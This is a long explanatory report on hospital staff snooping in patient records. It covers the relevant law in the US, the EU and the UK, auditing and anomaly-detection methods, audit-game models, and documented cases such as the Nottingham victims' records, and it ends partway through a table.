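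HHS has completed a separate revision of the Privacy Rule. It cuts the time hospitals have to answer patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15, and adds a formal definition of an electronic health record. The revision's publication date is 19 November 2026 and its effective date is 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Until the revision takes effect, the minimum-necessary provisions described above remain in force.

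### I v. Finland

The leading European case on hospital snooping is *I v. Finland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2008. The court hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe, which includes more countries than the European Union.

The applicant, whom the court called I, was a nurse in the eye clinic of a Finnish public hospital, and another clinic there was treating her for HIV. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her HIV. At the time, hospital staff could freely consult the patient register, which included diagnoses. After she told her doctor what she suspected, the hospital restricted access to the treating clinic's staff and registered her under a false name.

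In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had read her file. The hospital could not tell them because its system showed only the five most recent consultations, listed by department and not by person, and deleted those once the file went back to the archive. She then sued for damages. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of colleagues' remarks about her infection, but she lost because she could not prove that anyone had read the file unlawfully.

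The European Court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. She did not have to identify a snooper, because the violation was the failure to protect her records. Finnish law already required the hospital to secure personal data against unauthorised access, and the court treated the hospital's breach of that law as decisive. The court also thought it wrong to make her prove who had looked, since the hospital's poor record-keeping had deprived her of the evidence.

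The Finnish government argued that she had been able to claim compensation. The court held that this was not enough, because the state had to provide practical and effective protection to "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place". She also could not win damages without a log that the hospital had failed to keep.

Taken literally, that sentence would forbid break-the-glass, since any override that opens a chart for an honest doctor can also open it for a dishonest one. But the court also said that the applicant would have been better placed if the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her *or* kept a log of everyone who opened her file. The hospital had done neither at the relevant time. The judgment therefore clearly condemns wide access without a usable log, but the court did not have to decide whether a complete log could make up for wide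 access. It also did not consider emergencies.

### The GDPR and the HagaZiekenhuis fine

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and health data is among the categories it protects most strictly. Article 32 requires organisations to adopt security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. It does not prescribe role-based access, break-the-glass or any schedule for reviewing logs, so regulators and courts have to decide what is appropriate in a hospital.

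In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000. The year before, it had emerged that dozens of the hospital's staff had opened the file of a Dutch reality-television star without needing to. The authority fined the hospital because it did not require two-factor authentication (for example, a password and a staff card) and did not check its access logs regularly enough. The authority also threatened further penalties of up to €300,000 if the hospital did not improve. In 2021 a court in The Hague reduced the fine to €350,000 but agreed that the hospital had broken the law.

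Both failings concern accountability. A hospital with weak log-ins cannot be sure who used an account, and one that seldom reads its logs will miss most of the misuse they record. HagaZiekenhuis kept a log of who opened each file, unlike the Finnish hospital, but the authority still found its security inadequate. The authority did not base the fine on how many charts staff could open, so the case gives little guidance on how narrow everyday access must be.

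### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2025, gives patients direct control over some of this access. It requires member states to set up electronic services that let patients and health professionals access health records, including those from other EU countries.

Under Article 8, patients may restrict health professionals' access to all or part of their data. The service must warn patients that doing so may affect their care, and professionals must not be able to see that a restriction exists. Concealing the restriction protects patients who don't want to explain it, but a doctor may mistake an incomplete record for a complete one.

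Article 11 contains the emergency exception. A professional may access restricted data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which in practice means when there is a threat to life or serious danger to health. The system must log the event clearly and make the entry easily accessible to the patient. This is break-the-glass in the strict sense, although the Regulation does not call it that. A doctor who cannot see that data is hidden may not know there is a reason to break the glass, and national rules will have to solve this problem.

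Article 9 entitles patients to information about any access to their data through the professionals' access service, including in an emergency. The information must include which provider or individual had access, when, and to which data. Patients must get it free of charge and without delay, and it must remain available for at least three years. They can also receive automatic notifications. Member states may limit the right in exceptional cases, for instance if disclosure would endanger a health professional.

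The GDPR alone gives patients less. In the 2023 *Pankki S* case, about a Finnish bank employee who was also the bank's customer, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why an organisation consulted their data. They are not generally entitled to the names of employees who did so on the organisation's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights.

The Regulation does not yet require hospitals to provide any of this. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, and most of its general provisions apply from 26 March 2027. The patients' rights described here apply to patient summaries, prescriptions and dispensing records from 26 March 2029, and to medical images, test results and discharge reports from 26 March 2031.

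### United Kingdom

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which places a similar security duty on hospitals. Snooping on patient records breaches data protection rules, and two criminal offences also apply to the person who does it.

Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to obtain personal data knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the controller, the organisation responsible for the data. In a hospital, the controller is normally the NHS trust that runs it. The trust consents to staff reading charts for work, so a nurse who reads one out of curiosity acts without its consent, even though the nurse's password works. A person charged with the offence has a defence if they can show that obtaining the data was justified in the public interest, or that they reasonably believed the controller would have consented. The penalty is a fine.

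Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. In a 1999 case, an American Express employee could open any customer's account on her computer but had authority only over those assigned to her. The House of Lords held that authority to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The same reasoning applies to a hospital whose software lets staff open any chart but whose policy restricts which charts they may use.

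The offence does not require the attempt to succeed. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* accordingly lists deliberate attempts blocked by the software as a type of unlawful access. Opening the wrong chart by mistake is not unlawful, but the user should stop reading as soon as they notice the mistake.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, sent hospital trusts a guidance letter, *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, in July 2026 after press reports of staff looking up patients who had been in the news. In it, chief executive Jim Mackey asked trusts to educate staff and take a "tough approach" to offenders. Trusts that find unlawful access must consider reporting it to the police and to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

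The detailed advice on access controls is in NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, written for the information governance staff who advise trusts on handling data. It recommends controls that protect records without stopping staff from doing their jobs, and gives these examples:

- role-based access, which trusts should keep up to date and withdraw when people leave;
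- log-ins that require at least two proofs of identity;
- separate systems for especially sensitive data, such as sexual health records;
- masking parts of a record from users who do not need them;
- break-glass prompts for very sensitive records, or for patients outside the user's team.

NHS England also recommends single sign-on, which lets staff log in once for several systems, because it reduces the temptation to share passwords. It describes break-glass as a way to discourage misuse and support monitoring, a description that fits a warning better than an actual denial of access. More generally, it says that technical controls can discourage improper access where blocking it is "not possible or practical".

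Record systems must show who has opened each chart. A trust without automatic monitoring should check access reports by hand at regular intervals, and focus on higher-risk records because nobody can check them all. It should put someone in charge of audit standards, and set out in writing how often to audit, who does it and how staff should escalate concerns. It should also investigate complaints, and can check everything a particular employee has opened or everyone who has opened a particular patient's chart. NHS England lists warning signs, and says that people who work closely with a team are often best placed to spot unusual activity.

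The guidance covers overrides separately. When someone breaks the glass or overrides a privacy control, the organisation "should review the access to ensure it was appropriate". A trust that used overrides as often as Sørlandet would struggle to follow this advice.

The first version of the staff guidance worried some doctors. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, asked for clarification, and NHS England revised the text in August (Pye, 2026, *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*). The September 2026 version states that staff may open records for teaching, complaints, clinical audit and reviews of deaths, and to learn how patients they treated fared afterwards, subject to local rules. Staff may not use their work log-in to read their own records, or those of relatives who have given permission, unless an authorised work process covers it.

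These clarifications make an auditor's work harder, because a doctor with no current treatment relationship may still have a lawful reason to look at a record. Patients can help by asking an organisation who has opened their record and reporting anything suspicious.

### Can review replace restriction?

Suppose a hospital lets every clinician open every chart, identifies users reliably, and reviews its logs well. HIPAA probably permits this if the hospital has a written justification and clinicians open only the charts their work requires. NHS England would expect more restriction, at least for the most sensitive records, but its guidance lets trusts choose controls according to risk. Whether the GDPR permits it also depends on risk, and the HagaZiekenhuis case does not settle the question. *I v. Finland* gives patients their best argument against such a hospital because the court wanted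 breaches prevented, though it also suggested that a complete log would have helped.

The European Health Data Space goes further than any of these for the data it covers. Once a patient has restricted access, the hospital must block the clinician, not just review the logs afterwards, except when vital interests are at stake. A hospital cannot do this if its software can only warn users.

A US hospital that restricts access tightly but never reads its logs would violate HIPAA, because log review is a required specification. The Dutch authority fined HagaZiekenhuis partly for checking its logs too little, and an English trust that never read its logs would be ignoring NHS England's advice. Legislators and regulators thus give hospitals more freedom over how widely they open their charts than over whether they check who has used them.

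## How does an auditor tell snooping from legitimate access?

An audit log records that someone opened a chart but usually not why, and the reason a user types into a break-the-glass prompt may be unhelpful or false. So auditors compare log entries with other evidence, such as complaints, home addresses, appointments, duty rosters and the habits of colleagues.

Suppose Clare Hughes, a nurse on a cardiac ward, opens Martin Webb's chart at 21:40 on a Tuesday. He lives two doors away from her, and nobody has opened his chart for three years. The log entry would be the same whether she was curious about her neighbour or preparing for his visit to the cardiac clinic where she works on Thursdays, after his family doctor referred him there.

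### Complaints and spot checks

The simplest method is to wait for a complaint. If Webb hears about his own heart condition from another neighbour and complains, the auditor can list everyone who opened his chart and question those with no obvious reason to open it. The complaint narrows the search from millions of log entries to perhaps a few dozen. It is also evidence that the information got out, which the log can't show.

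One complaint can expose much more than the patient suspected. The case study *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, from the US agency that runs Medicare (CMS), describes a caller who asked to speak to a woman's daughter, recited details of an accident and offered a lawyer. After a complaint about the call, the hospital searched its log and found that two employees had improperly opened the patient's record. Both denied it, and the hospital dismissed them. It then searched the rest of the log and found that someone had opened thousands of records from a terminal that one of the employees used.

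This method fails if the patient never notices anything. A snooper who tells nobody gives the patient little to complain about.

Auditors can run spot checks without waiting for a complaint. NHS England suggests checking whether employees open records outside working hours or look at inactive records. It also suggests monitoring access to the charts of patients in the news and of staff who are patients where they work. Choosing entries at random is much less productive, as the Sørlandet trust example showed, and an auditor who comes across snooping may not recognise it.

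### Warning signs

Software can use rules to search the whole log for accesses that look risky. For example, it looks for staff who open their neighbours' charts by comparing addresses in the personnel file with those in the patient register. The table lists the warning signs in NHS England's July 2026 guidance, with an invented example of an innocent reason for each.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent reason |
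|---|---|
| The user's own record, or that of someone with the same name | A patient on the ward is a namesake |
| A colleague's record | The colleague is a patient of the user's department |
| A relative's record | The user is the only specialist on duty |
| The record of someone who lives nearby | Local hospitals treat local people |
| A well-known person's record | Somebody has to treat them |
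| A dead patient's record | The user is preparing a review of the death |
| A record inactive for more than a year | The patient has a new referral |
| Several records with the same surname | The user is looking for the right patient |
| A child's record, opened by someone with no child-specific role | The user is covering for a colleague |
| An unusually high number of records opened by one user | The user is clearing a backlog of letters |
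| One record opened unusually often | The patient is very ill and several departments are involved |

Hughes's access matches two of these signs, because Webb lives nearby and his record has been inactive for years. An auditor would probably look at it, and would then have to find out about the clinic.

Many flagged accesses have ordinary explanations. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system and found that five simple reasons could explain 16% to 43% of the high-risk ones. The rest are not an estimate of snooping, because a longer list of reasons would explain more of them. Some warning signs also appeared more often than the researchers expected in theory. Curiosity could explain this, but so could the fact that many hospital employees live near the hospital and are treated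 there.

There can also be too many alerts to review. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that on a typical workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff accessed records about 1.8 million times and the rules produced more than 30,000 alerts. At 15 minutes each, one day's alerts would take 7,500 hours to review.

### Searching for a legitimate reason

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for a legitimate reason for each access, so that an auditor can concentrate on those for which it finds none. The approach works because appointments, prescriptions and requests for X-rays all leave records in the hospital's database.

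An explanation is a chain of records that links the patient to the user. For Hughes's access, the software could build one like this:

1. The log shows that Hughes opened Webb's chart.
2. The appointments table shows that Webb has an appointment with Dr Shah on Thursday.
3. A table of working groups shows that Hughes works with Dr Shah.

The software can then report that Webb has an appointment with Dr Shah, who works with Hughes. If the appointment were with a dermatologist who had no link to Hughes, it would explain why somebody opened the chart but not why Hughes did.

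Each type of chain is a template that the software can apply to any patient and user. Administrators can write templates by hand, or the software can search for chains that explain at least a set share of accesses, such as 1%, and propose them for approval.

Hospitals often don't record who works with whom, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from the log. If *n<sub>i</sub>* people opened chart *i*, the strength of the link between users *u* and *v* is

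*W*(*u*, *v*) = Σ 1/*n<sub>i</sub>*²,

where the sum covers every chart that both of them opened. A chart that only those two people opened adds 1/4 to the link, while one that ten people opened adds only 1/100. A clustering algorithm then puts strongly linked users in the same group. One of the groups consisted of psychiatric staff and included medical students, some of whom were on a psychiatric rotation that week. A list of departments would have missed that connection.

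Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They learned the working groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh. The software could explain more than 94% of the seventh day's accesses.

That figure makes the method look better than it is. Most accesses were repeats, and the software accepts a user's earlier access to the same chart as an explanation. If Hughes snoops on Webb twice, her first visit explains her second. The results for first-time accesses are more informative:

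| Templates used | First-time accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Handwritten: an appointment, visit or document involving the user personally | 11% |
| Found by software: the shortest chains | 34% |
| Found by software: longer chains, typically combining two types of event | 51% |
| Found by software: chains that include working groups | 73% |

The software's templates also drew on laboratory test, medication and radiology data, which the handwritten templates did not use. The percentages for the software's templates come from the seventh day only.

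The week's log contained about 500,000 different pairs of user and patient, so even if the method had explained 73% of them, auditors would have had about 135,000 first-time accesses left to consider. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. Their work was legitimate, but the data did not record why each nurse had treated each patient. Fabbri and LeFevre argue that the method could explain more accesses if the data were complete.

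The opposite error is to explain away an access that was really snooping. To test for this, the researchers created fake accesses by pairing users and patients at random. With working groups of one size, about 93% of the accesses the software explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology data, this fell to 66%, or roughly one fake access for every two real ones. Real snooping may be harder to detect than these fake accesses, because people don't choose their victims at random. A nurse is much more likely to be curious about a patient on a neighbouring ward than about one picked at random from 124,000.

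A hospital district in Finland tried a similar approach with duty rosters. *Preliminary validation of treatment relationship confirmed by event log applications* (Ristimäki, Pohjanvuori and Pätsi, 2015) describes software that looks for a referral, booking or admission in the unit, or group of units, where the employee was working. On two test days, it could not confirm a treatment relationship for 1.6% to 3.2% of log entries in the four main care sectors, or for 7.2% in the radiology system. The researchers stress that these figures do not measure misuse. Entries went unconfirmed mainly because users worked in medical support services, but also for other reasons, including missing or badly grouped unit information. Some staff, such as archivists, billing staff and infection-control nurses, have to open charts for their jobs but never have a treatment relationship that the software could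 find.

Stark and colleagues developed a method that needs less data. They classified more than 60,000 accesses at a large university medical centre as plausible or questionable, and checked the results by hand and with outside experts. The hospital's data protection officer, who had previously checked random samples, could now concentrate on the questionable accesses.

### Comparing users with their peers

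Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, without needing a list of warning signs or a recorded reason for each access. Chen and Malin developed one version for hospital logs in 2011. As Fabbri and LeFevre describe it, the method measures how far each user's pattern of access deviates from that of others who open similar charts. Hughes's accesses would normally overlap with those of other cardiac nurses. If in one month she opened 40 charts that none of them had opened, the overlap would shrink and the software could flag her.

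One look at Webb's chart would barely change her anomaly score. Fabbri and LeFevre raise this objection and argue that checking individual accesses works better when employees generally behave well but occasionally look up a celebrity. They also note that an anomaly score does not clearly show why a user is suspicious.

Menon and colleagues (2014) applied collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), they modelled the relationships between users and patients, and compared what each user did with patterns inferred from similar users. An auditor can use the same technique to look for users who opened charts that similar users would be unlikely to open.

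*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) studied break-the-glass access with the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. It divided users into subgroups and profiled each user and subgroup with histograms, which are bar charts of how often something happens. Comparing the profiles shows how far a user's behaviour differs from that of their peers. For example, if most emergency doctors break the glass at all hours and one does so almost entirely just before going home, an auditor can see the difference in the charts without knowing statistics. Experts at the hospital found the histograms easy to understand and useful for investigating suspicious behaviour. Their opinion is good evidence that auditors could work with the method, but it does not show how much snooping it would catch.

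Newer methods use neural networks such as variational autoencoders, which compress the description of each access into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct the original. A network trained on ordinary accesses reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, published in May 2026, applies this technique to health records and notes that tests on real audit logs are still rare. The April 2026 review that describes Menon's work also found that early research had no validated measures of success and mostly covered single health care providers.

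Unusual access is often legitimate. A nurse who covers a shift on another ward will look unusual, and so will the hospital's only specialist in a rare disease. Snooping can also look normal if enough people do it. Dozens of employees at HagaZiekenhuis opened the same celebrity's file, and comparing each of them with their peers might have made them look less unusual. Counting how many people had opened the file would have worked better.

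### Learning from reviewed cases

Classifiers learn from past accesses that reviewers have labelled as suspicious or appropriate. Boxwala and colleagues developed this approach for health records in 2011. They combined data from several hospital systems and trained models to score how suspicious each access is, as Ristimäki and colleagues explain.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, adds up a weight for each feature of an access and converts the total *z* into a probability of snooping, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). In an invented example, an ordinary access has a total of −7, or a 0.09% chance of snooping. Training has given a weight of +2 to living nearby, +1.5 to an inactive record and −4 to an appointment in the user's clinic that week. If Webb has no appointment, Hughes's access totals −3.5, or 2.9%. If he has one, it totals −7.5, or 0.06%. The classifier can therefore weigh the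 warning signs against the innocent explanation, while a rule about neighbours would flag the access in both cases.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a program that detects snooping, because snooping is rare. If one access in 1,000 is snooping, a program that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Hurst, Tekinerdogan and colleagues, in *Securing electronic health records against insider-threats*, report accuracy of about 99% on labelled data from a British hospital, but that figure on its own doesn't show how much snooping their method catches.

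Two better measures are precision, the share of flagged accesses that really are misuse, and recall, the share of misuse that the software flags. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reviewed 18 studies and then compared several methods on simulated logs. One method had the best precision, 65.5%, and another had the best recall, 97.7%. In a separate test that only classified behaviour as malicious or non-malicious, three methods reached 99.8% precision. However, researchers decide what misuse looks like in a simulation, and real snoopers may behave differently.

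Real labels have problems too, because reviewers can label only the cases they examine, which tend to be those flagged by a complaint or rule. A classifier trained on those cases may become very good at finding nurses who look up their neighbours but miss kinds of snooping that nobody has investigated.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when snooping is rare. Suppose staff at a hospital open charts 1,000,000 times a month and 0.1% of those accesses are snooping. A detector that catches 90% of the snooping and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accesses would produce 10,890 alerts a month, of which 9,990 would be false.

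| | Accesses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Snooping | 1,000 | 900 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. Reviewing all the alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 2,700 hours a month, the full-time work of about 17 people. This detector is 99% accurate, the same figure that Hurst and colleagues report.

More generally, if *π* is the share of accesses that are snooping, *s* the share of snooping that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate accesses that it wrongly flags, the share of correct alerts is

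*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Catching more snooping barely improves this share. Even if a detector caught every case, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

Privacy offices work on a much smaller scale. Johns Hopkins uses commercial monitoring software, and its privacy office receives and investigates about 20 to 40 cases a month, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018). By then, the office had identified 237 violations, many of which led to disciplinary action.

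Combining methods can shorten the review. Suppose the hospital first sets aside every access that has an explanation in its database, and that this removes 94% of legitimate accesses and a third of the snooping. That leaves 59,940 legitimate accesses and 667 cases of snooping. If the detector worked as well on these as before, it would produce about 600 correct alerts and 600 false ones, and reviewing them would take 300 hours instead of 2,700. But the hospital would miss 300 of the 900 cases the detector would have caught on its own. The detector would probably also do worse than this, because the remaining legitimate accesses would be the unusual ones, which are hardest to tell from snooping.

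### Choosing what to inspect

A hospital that cannot review every alert has to decide which ones to check. If it always checks the most serious types first, staff may work out which types it ignores. Researchers study this problem with audit games, mathematical models in which snoopers respond to the auditor's choices.

In Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, the hospital moves first. It chooses the probability of inspecting each target, such as access to a particular chart, and a level of punishment *x*. A would-be snooper knows these choices and picks the target with the best expected payoff. If the hospital inspects that target with probability *p*, the snooper's payoff is

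*p*(*A* − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*B*,

where *A* is what the snooper gains if the hospital inspects, before any punishment, and *B* is the gain if it does not.

In an invented example, a hospital can inspect access to only one of three charts each day. A snooper gains 6 from reading a celebrity's chart undetected, 3 from a colleague's and 1 from a neighbour's. A snooper who is caught gains nothing and loses 2. If the hospital always inspects the celebrity's chart, the snooper reads the colleague's and gains 3. The hospital does better by choosing at random, inspecting the celebrity's chart on 62% of days, the colleague's on 38% and the neighbour's never. The snooper's expected gain is then only about 1.1 from the celebrity's or colleague's chart and 1 from the neighbour's.

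With a punishment this mild, the hospital can't deter all snooping. That would require inspecting the three charts with probabilities of at least 75%, 60% and 33%, which add up to about 1.7 inspections a day, more than the one available. If the punishment were 10, the required probabilities would be 38%, 23% and 9%, and one inspection a day would be enough.

However, the hospital's payoff in the model includes a loss that grows with the punishment, *x*, even if the hospital never catches anyone, because fear of punishment makes it a worse place to work and can reduce productivity. In the example, a punishment of about 5.8 is just enough to deter snooping on all three charts, so anything harsher adds to the loss without deterring more snooping.

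Blocki and colleagues also developed an efficient way to compute a near-optimal strategy. They note that Zhao and Johnson modelled audits of break-the-glass access in 2008 but worked out solutions by hand for specific payoffs. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extended the model to several inspectors who can each check only some targets, as when managers review only their own staff.

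The Vanderbilt researchers adapted audit games to alerts. In their 2018 model, the hospital randomizes the order in which it reviews types of alert and limits the time it spends on each type, so a snooper cannot rely on the auditors running out of time before they reach a particular type. In tests on a month and a half of Vanderbilt's logs, this strategy did better than simpler ones that ignored how snoopers would respond.

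Warning users before they open a record can let a hospital prevent more snooping with the same number of inspections. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes software that decides after each suspicious request whether to warn the user that someone may investigate. In the earlier example of the celebrity's chart, with a punishment of 2, suppose the hospital can inspect only 30% of such requests. Without warnings, a snooper always goes ahead, because the expected payoff is 3.6. But the hospital can warn 40% of users and inspect 75% of the requests that follow a warning, which uses the same 30%. A 75% chance of inspection is just enough to make a warned snooper turn back. The hospital then prevents 40% of the snooping but no longer catches the rest, because it never inspects requests without a warning.

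Warnings can also scare off legitimate users, which the model counts as a loss. In a test on more than 10 million accesses at Vanderbilt, including over 26,000 alerts, the model gave the auditor a higher expected payoff than methods without warnings. This payoff is calculated from assumed gains and losses, and doesn't measure how many snoopers were caught.

Work on audit games continues outside health care. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study people who may lie to obtain benefits or loans, and design audits for the worst case, in which applicants lie in whatever way hurts the auditor most. Their model leaves out the harm of a fearful workplace, so raising penalties can only help the auditor. That assumption is more reasonable for a benefits agency than for a hospital.

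All of these models assume that snoopers know the odds of being caught and weigh them rationally, but a nurse who opens a chart on impulse may do neither.

### Curiosity on the right ward

None of these methods can reliably detect snooping by someone who appears to have a reason to look. Suppose Webb is now a patient on Hughes's ward, another nurse is looking after him, and Hughes has no connection to him outside work. On a quiet night, she reads his chart out of curiosity.

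No warning sign applies. The database links her to Webb through the colleagues who are treating him, so the software finds an explanation. Her access looks normal because other cardiac nurses open cardiac patients' charts all the time. A classifier is unlikely to have learned from similar cases, because nobody would have had a reason to review them. Webb will not complain unless she tells someone.

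A stricter rule could flag every nurse who opened the chart without being assigned to the patient. But that would include nurses who answered his call bell, covered a break or checked his medicines, and auditors would soon have too many alerts again. Logging which parts of the chart a nurse opened would help only a little. A cardiac nurse who opened an old psychiatric letter that seems irrelevant to her work might have been checking whether the patient's psychiatric drugs could affect his heart.

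The opposite problem is a legitimate access whose reason left no trace. Ristimäki and colleagues mention specialists who give advice by telephone and staff who handle prescription renewal requests. These accesses may look more suspicious to an auditor than Hughes's. The auditor has to ask the user for an explanation and check it with colleagues before deciding that anyone has done wrong.

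## Who has looked without a reason, and how were they found out?

Most people publicly known to have snooped on patient records were hospital staff who looked up someone famous or in the news. Their employers usually found out by checking the access log, either because the patient was prominent or because a patient or relative asked who had looked. Staff also look up relatives, colleagues and neighbours, but few of those cases become public.

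### American patients in the news

ProPublica, an American news organisation, has compiled a partial list of high-profile snooping cases from press reports. The table gives eight of them.

| Patient | Reported | Who looked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Clooney, actor | October 2007 | 27 workers at a New Jersey hospital | A month's suspension without pay |
| Britney Spears, singer | March 2008 | At least 25 staff at UCLA, including six doctors | Moves to dismiss at least 13; suspension or other discipline for the rest |
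| Richard Collier, American football player paralysed in a shooting | November 2008 | 20 workers at a Florida hospital | Dismissal |
| Nadya Suleman, mother of octuplets | March 2009 | 21 employees and two doctors at a California hospital | 15 dismissals or forced resignations; other discipline for eight; a $250,000 state fine |
| Anne Pressly, television presenter who died after an attack | October 2009 | A doctor and two former workers at an Arkansas hospital | Guilty pleas, probation and fines |
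| Michael Jackson, singer | June 2010 | Two employees and two contract workers at UCLA | Dismissal; a $95,000 state fine |
| Gabrielle Giffords, politician wounded in a shooting | January 2011 | Three employees and a contract nurse at an Arizona hospital | Dismissal |
| Reportedly the mother of a five-year-old found dead | August 2015 | 14 workers at a Virginia clinic | Dismissal or other discipline |

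In January 2010 a former employee of UCLA, a university health system in Los Angeles, pleaded guilty to four counts of illegally reading records, mostly those of celebrities and other prominent patients, and received a four-month prison sentence. In July 2011 UCLA agreed to pay the federal government $865,000 to settle allegations that its staff had snooped on two celebrity patients.

In January 2019, the actor Jussie Smollett reportedly went to the emergency room at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago after an alleged attack, which the police later accused him of staging. Some employees searched for his name, and some of them opened his chart. The hospital reviewed its access logs and fired the staff it judged to have snooped, according to The HIPAA Journal's *‘Dozens’ of Northwestern Memorial Hospital Employees Fired*. CBS Chicago reported dozens of dismissals and NBC Chicago at least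 50, but the hospital cited HIPAA and would not confirm a figure, or even that Smollett had been a patient.

Hospitals rarely publish the reasons staff give. An exception came about through a public records request by the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, which obtained the dismissal letters of five employees of Hennepin Healthcare. They had looked up a "high profile patient", evidently George Floyd, who died in May 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck. The letters went out about two months later. Mannix (2020), in *In wake of George Floyd's death, Hennepin Healthcare employees fired*, describes three of the explanations:

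- An office worker in the ambulance department was worried about the safety of the paramedics who had treated the patient.
- An employee of the surgery clinic admitted searching for the name, denied reading anything, and could not say why they had searched.
- A laboratory technician opened the record because the medical examiner wanted blood samples. Days later, when colleagues were discussing the news coverage, the technician told them what the record said.

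The technician apparently had a good reason to open the record. The breach was the conversation afterwards, which an auditor who checked only whether the access was justified would have missed.

Unlike cases that centre on one famous patient, the case of Yakima Valley Memorial, a community hospital in Washington state, involved 419 people. HHS investigated allegations that several of the hospital's security guards had improperly opened their records. In 2023 the hospital agreed to pay $240,000, update its policies and train its staff. Narrower access roles might have prevented much of this, since a security guard has little need to read medical records.

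### The Nottingham victims

A British case is the best documented because a public inquiry has taken evidence on it. On 13 June 2023 Valdo Calocane killed Barnaby Webber, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Ian Coates in Nottingham and seriously injured three other people. All six went to the emergency department of Queen's Medical Centre, part of Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust. The trust's medical director describes what happened to their records in *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026).

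The trust employs about 19,000 people. Its role-based access did not limit clinicians to their own patients. The main record system warned users about improper access when they logged in, but not when they opened a chart, and the trust's four other core systems had no warnings of their own. Every access went into a log. After the attacks, the trust took no special steps to protect the victims' records.

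For 16 months nobody at the trust suspected anything. Shehmar sets out how the snooping then came to light:

1. By early October 2024, a solicitor for the bereaved families had asked a neighbouring NHS trust who had opened the dead victims' records. Some of the neighbour's staff worked in the hospital's emergency department, so it asked the hospital trust whether any of them had looked.
2. In November, the hospital trust searched its logs, replied that none of the neighbour's staff had opened the records, and closed the case.
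3. In December, the neighbour identified a doctor who worked for both trusts and asked for another check.
4. In February 2025, the hospital trust found that this doctor had opened all three records during a night shift six days after the attacks. Its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, then went through everyone else's accesses and estimated that 20 to 30 were improper.

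The evidence had been in the log since June 2023. When the trust searched the log in November 2024, it was looking for another organisation's employees and apparently did not ask whether its own staff had a reason to look. It began asking that nearly three months later.

The trust wrote to the families on 20 February 2025, a day after an anonymous email warned that the *Daily Mail* knew about the snooping. By then it had not thought to check the records of the three survivors. Solicitors for two of them asked about their clients' records in March, and the trust found suspicious accesses to both. It identified the third survivor from press reports, checked the log for his record and found suspicious accesses there too.

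The trust took more than a year to work out who had looked without a legitimate reason. Managers interviewed staff and filled in a six-page form on each, and a panel compared the answers with shift patterns and lists of people involved in the victims' care. Anyone whose explanation did not satisfy the panel went on to a formal investigation by an outside consultant. According to the *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026), by February 2026 the trust had identified 98 people who had opened the dead victims' records. It judged that 50 had acted legitimately, and a barrister who reviewed those decisions found no reason to reopen any. The other 48 went to formal investigation. Nine had no case to answer, four investigations were unfinished, and the remaining 35 people were due before disciplinary panels.

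The survivors' records were harder to assess because their treatment had continued, so many more staff had good reason to open them. The trust asked 164 people to account for their access. It had completed 139 of these inquiries by February 2026 and referred 60 people for formal investigation.

In May 2026 the trust announced the first outcomes for staff who had opened the dead victims' records. According to Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*, it had dismissed 11 people, given 12 a final written warning and given two a first written warning. *Attacks survivors 'not considered' after data breach*, a news report from the inquiry, gives their jobs:

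| | Dismissed | Final written warning |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 4 |
| Nurses | 4 | 5 |
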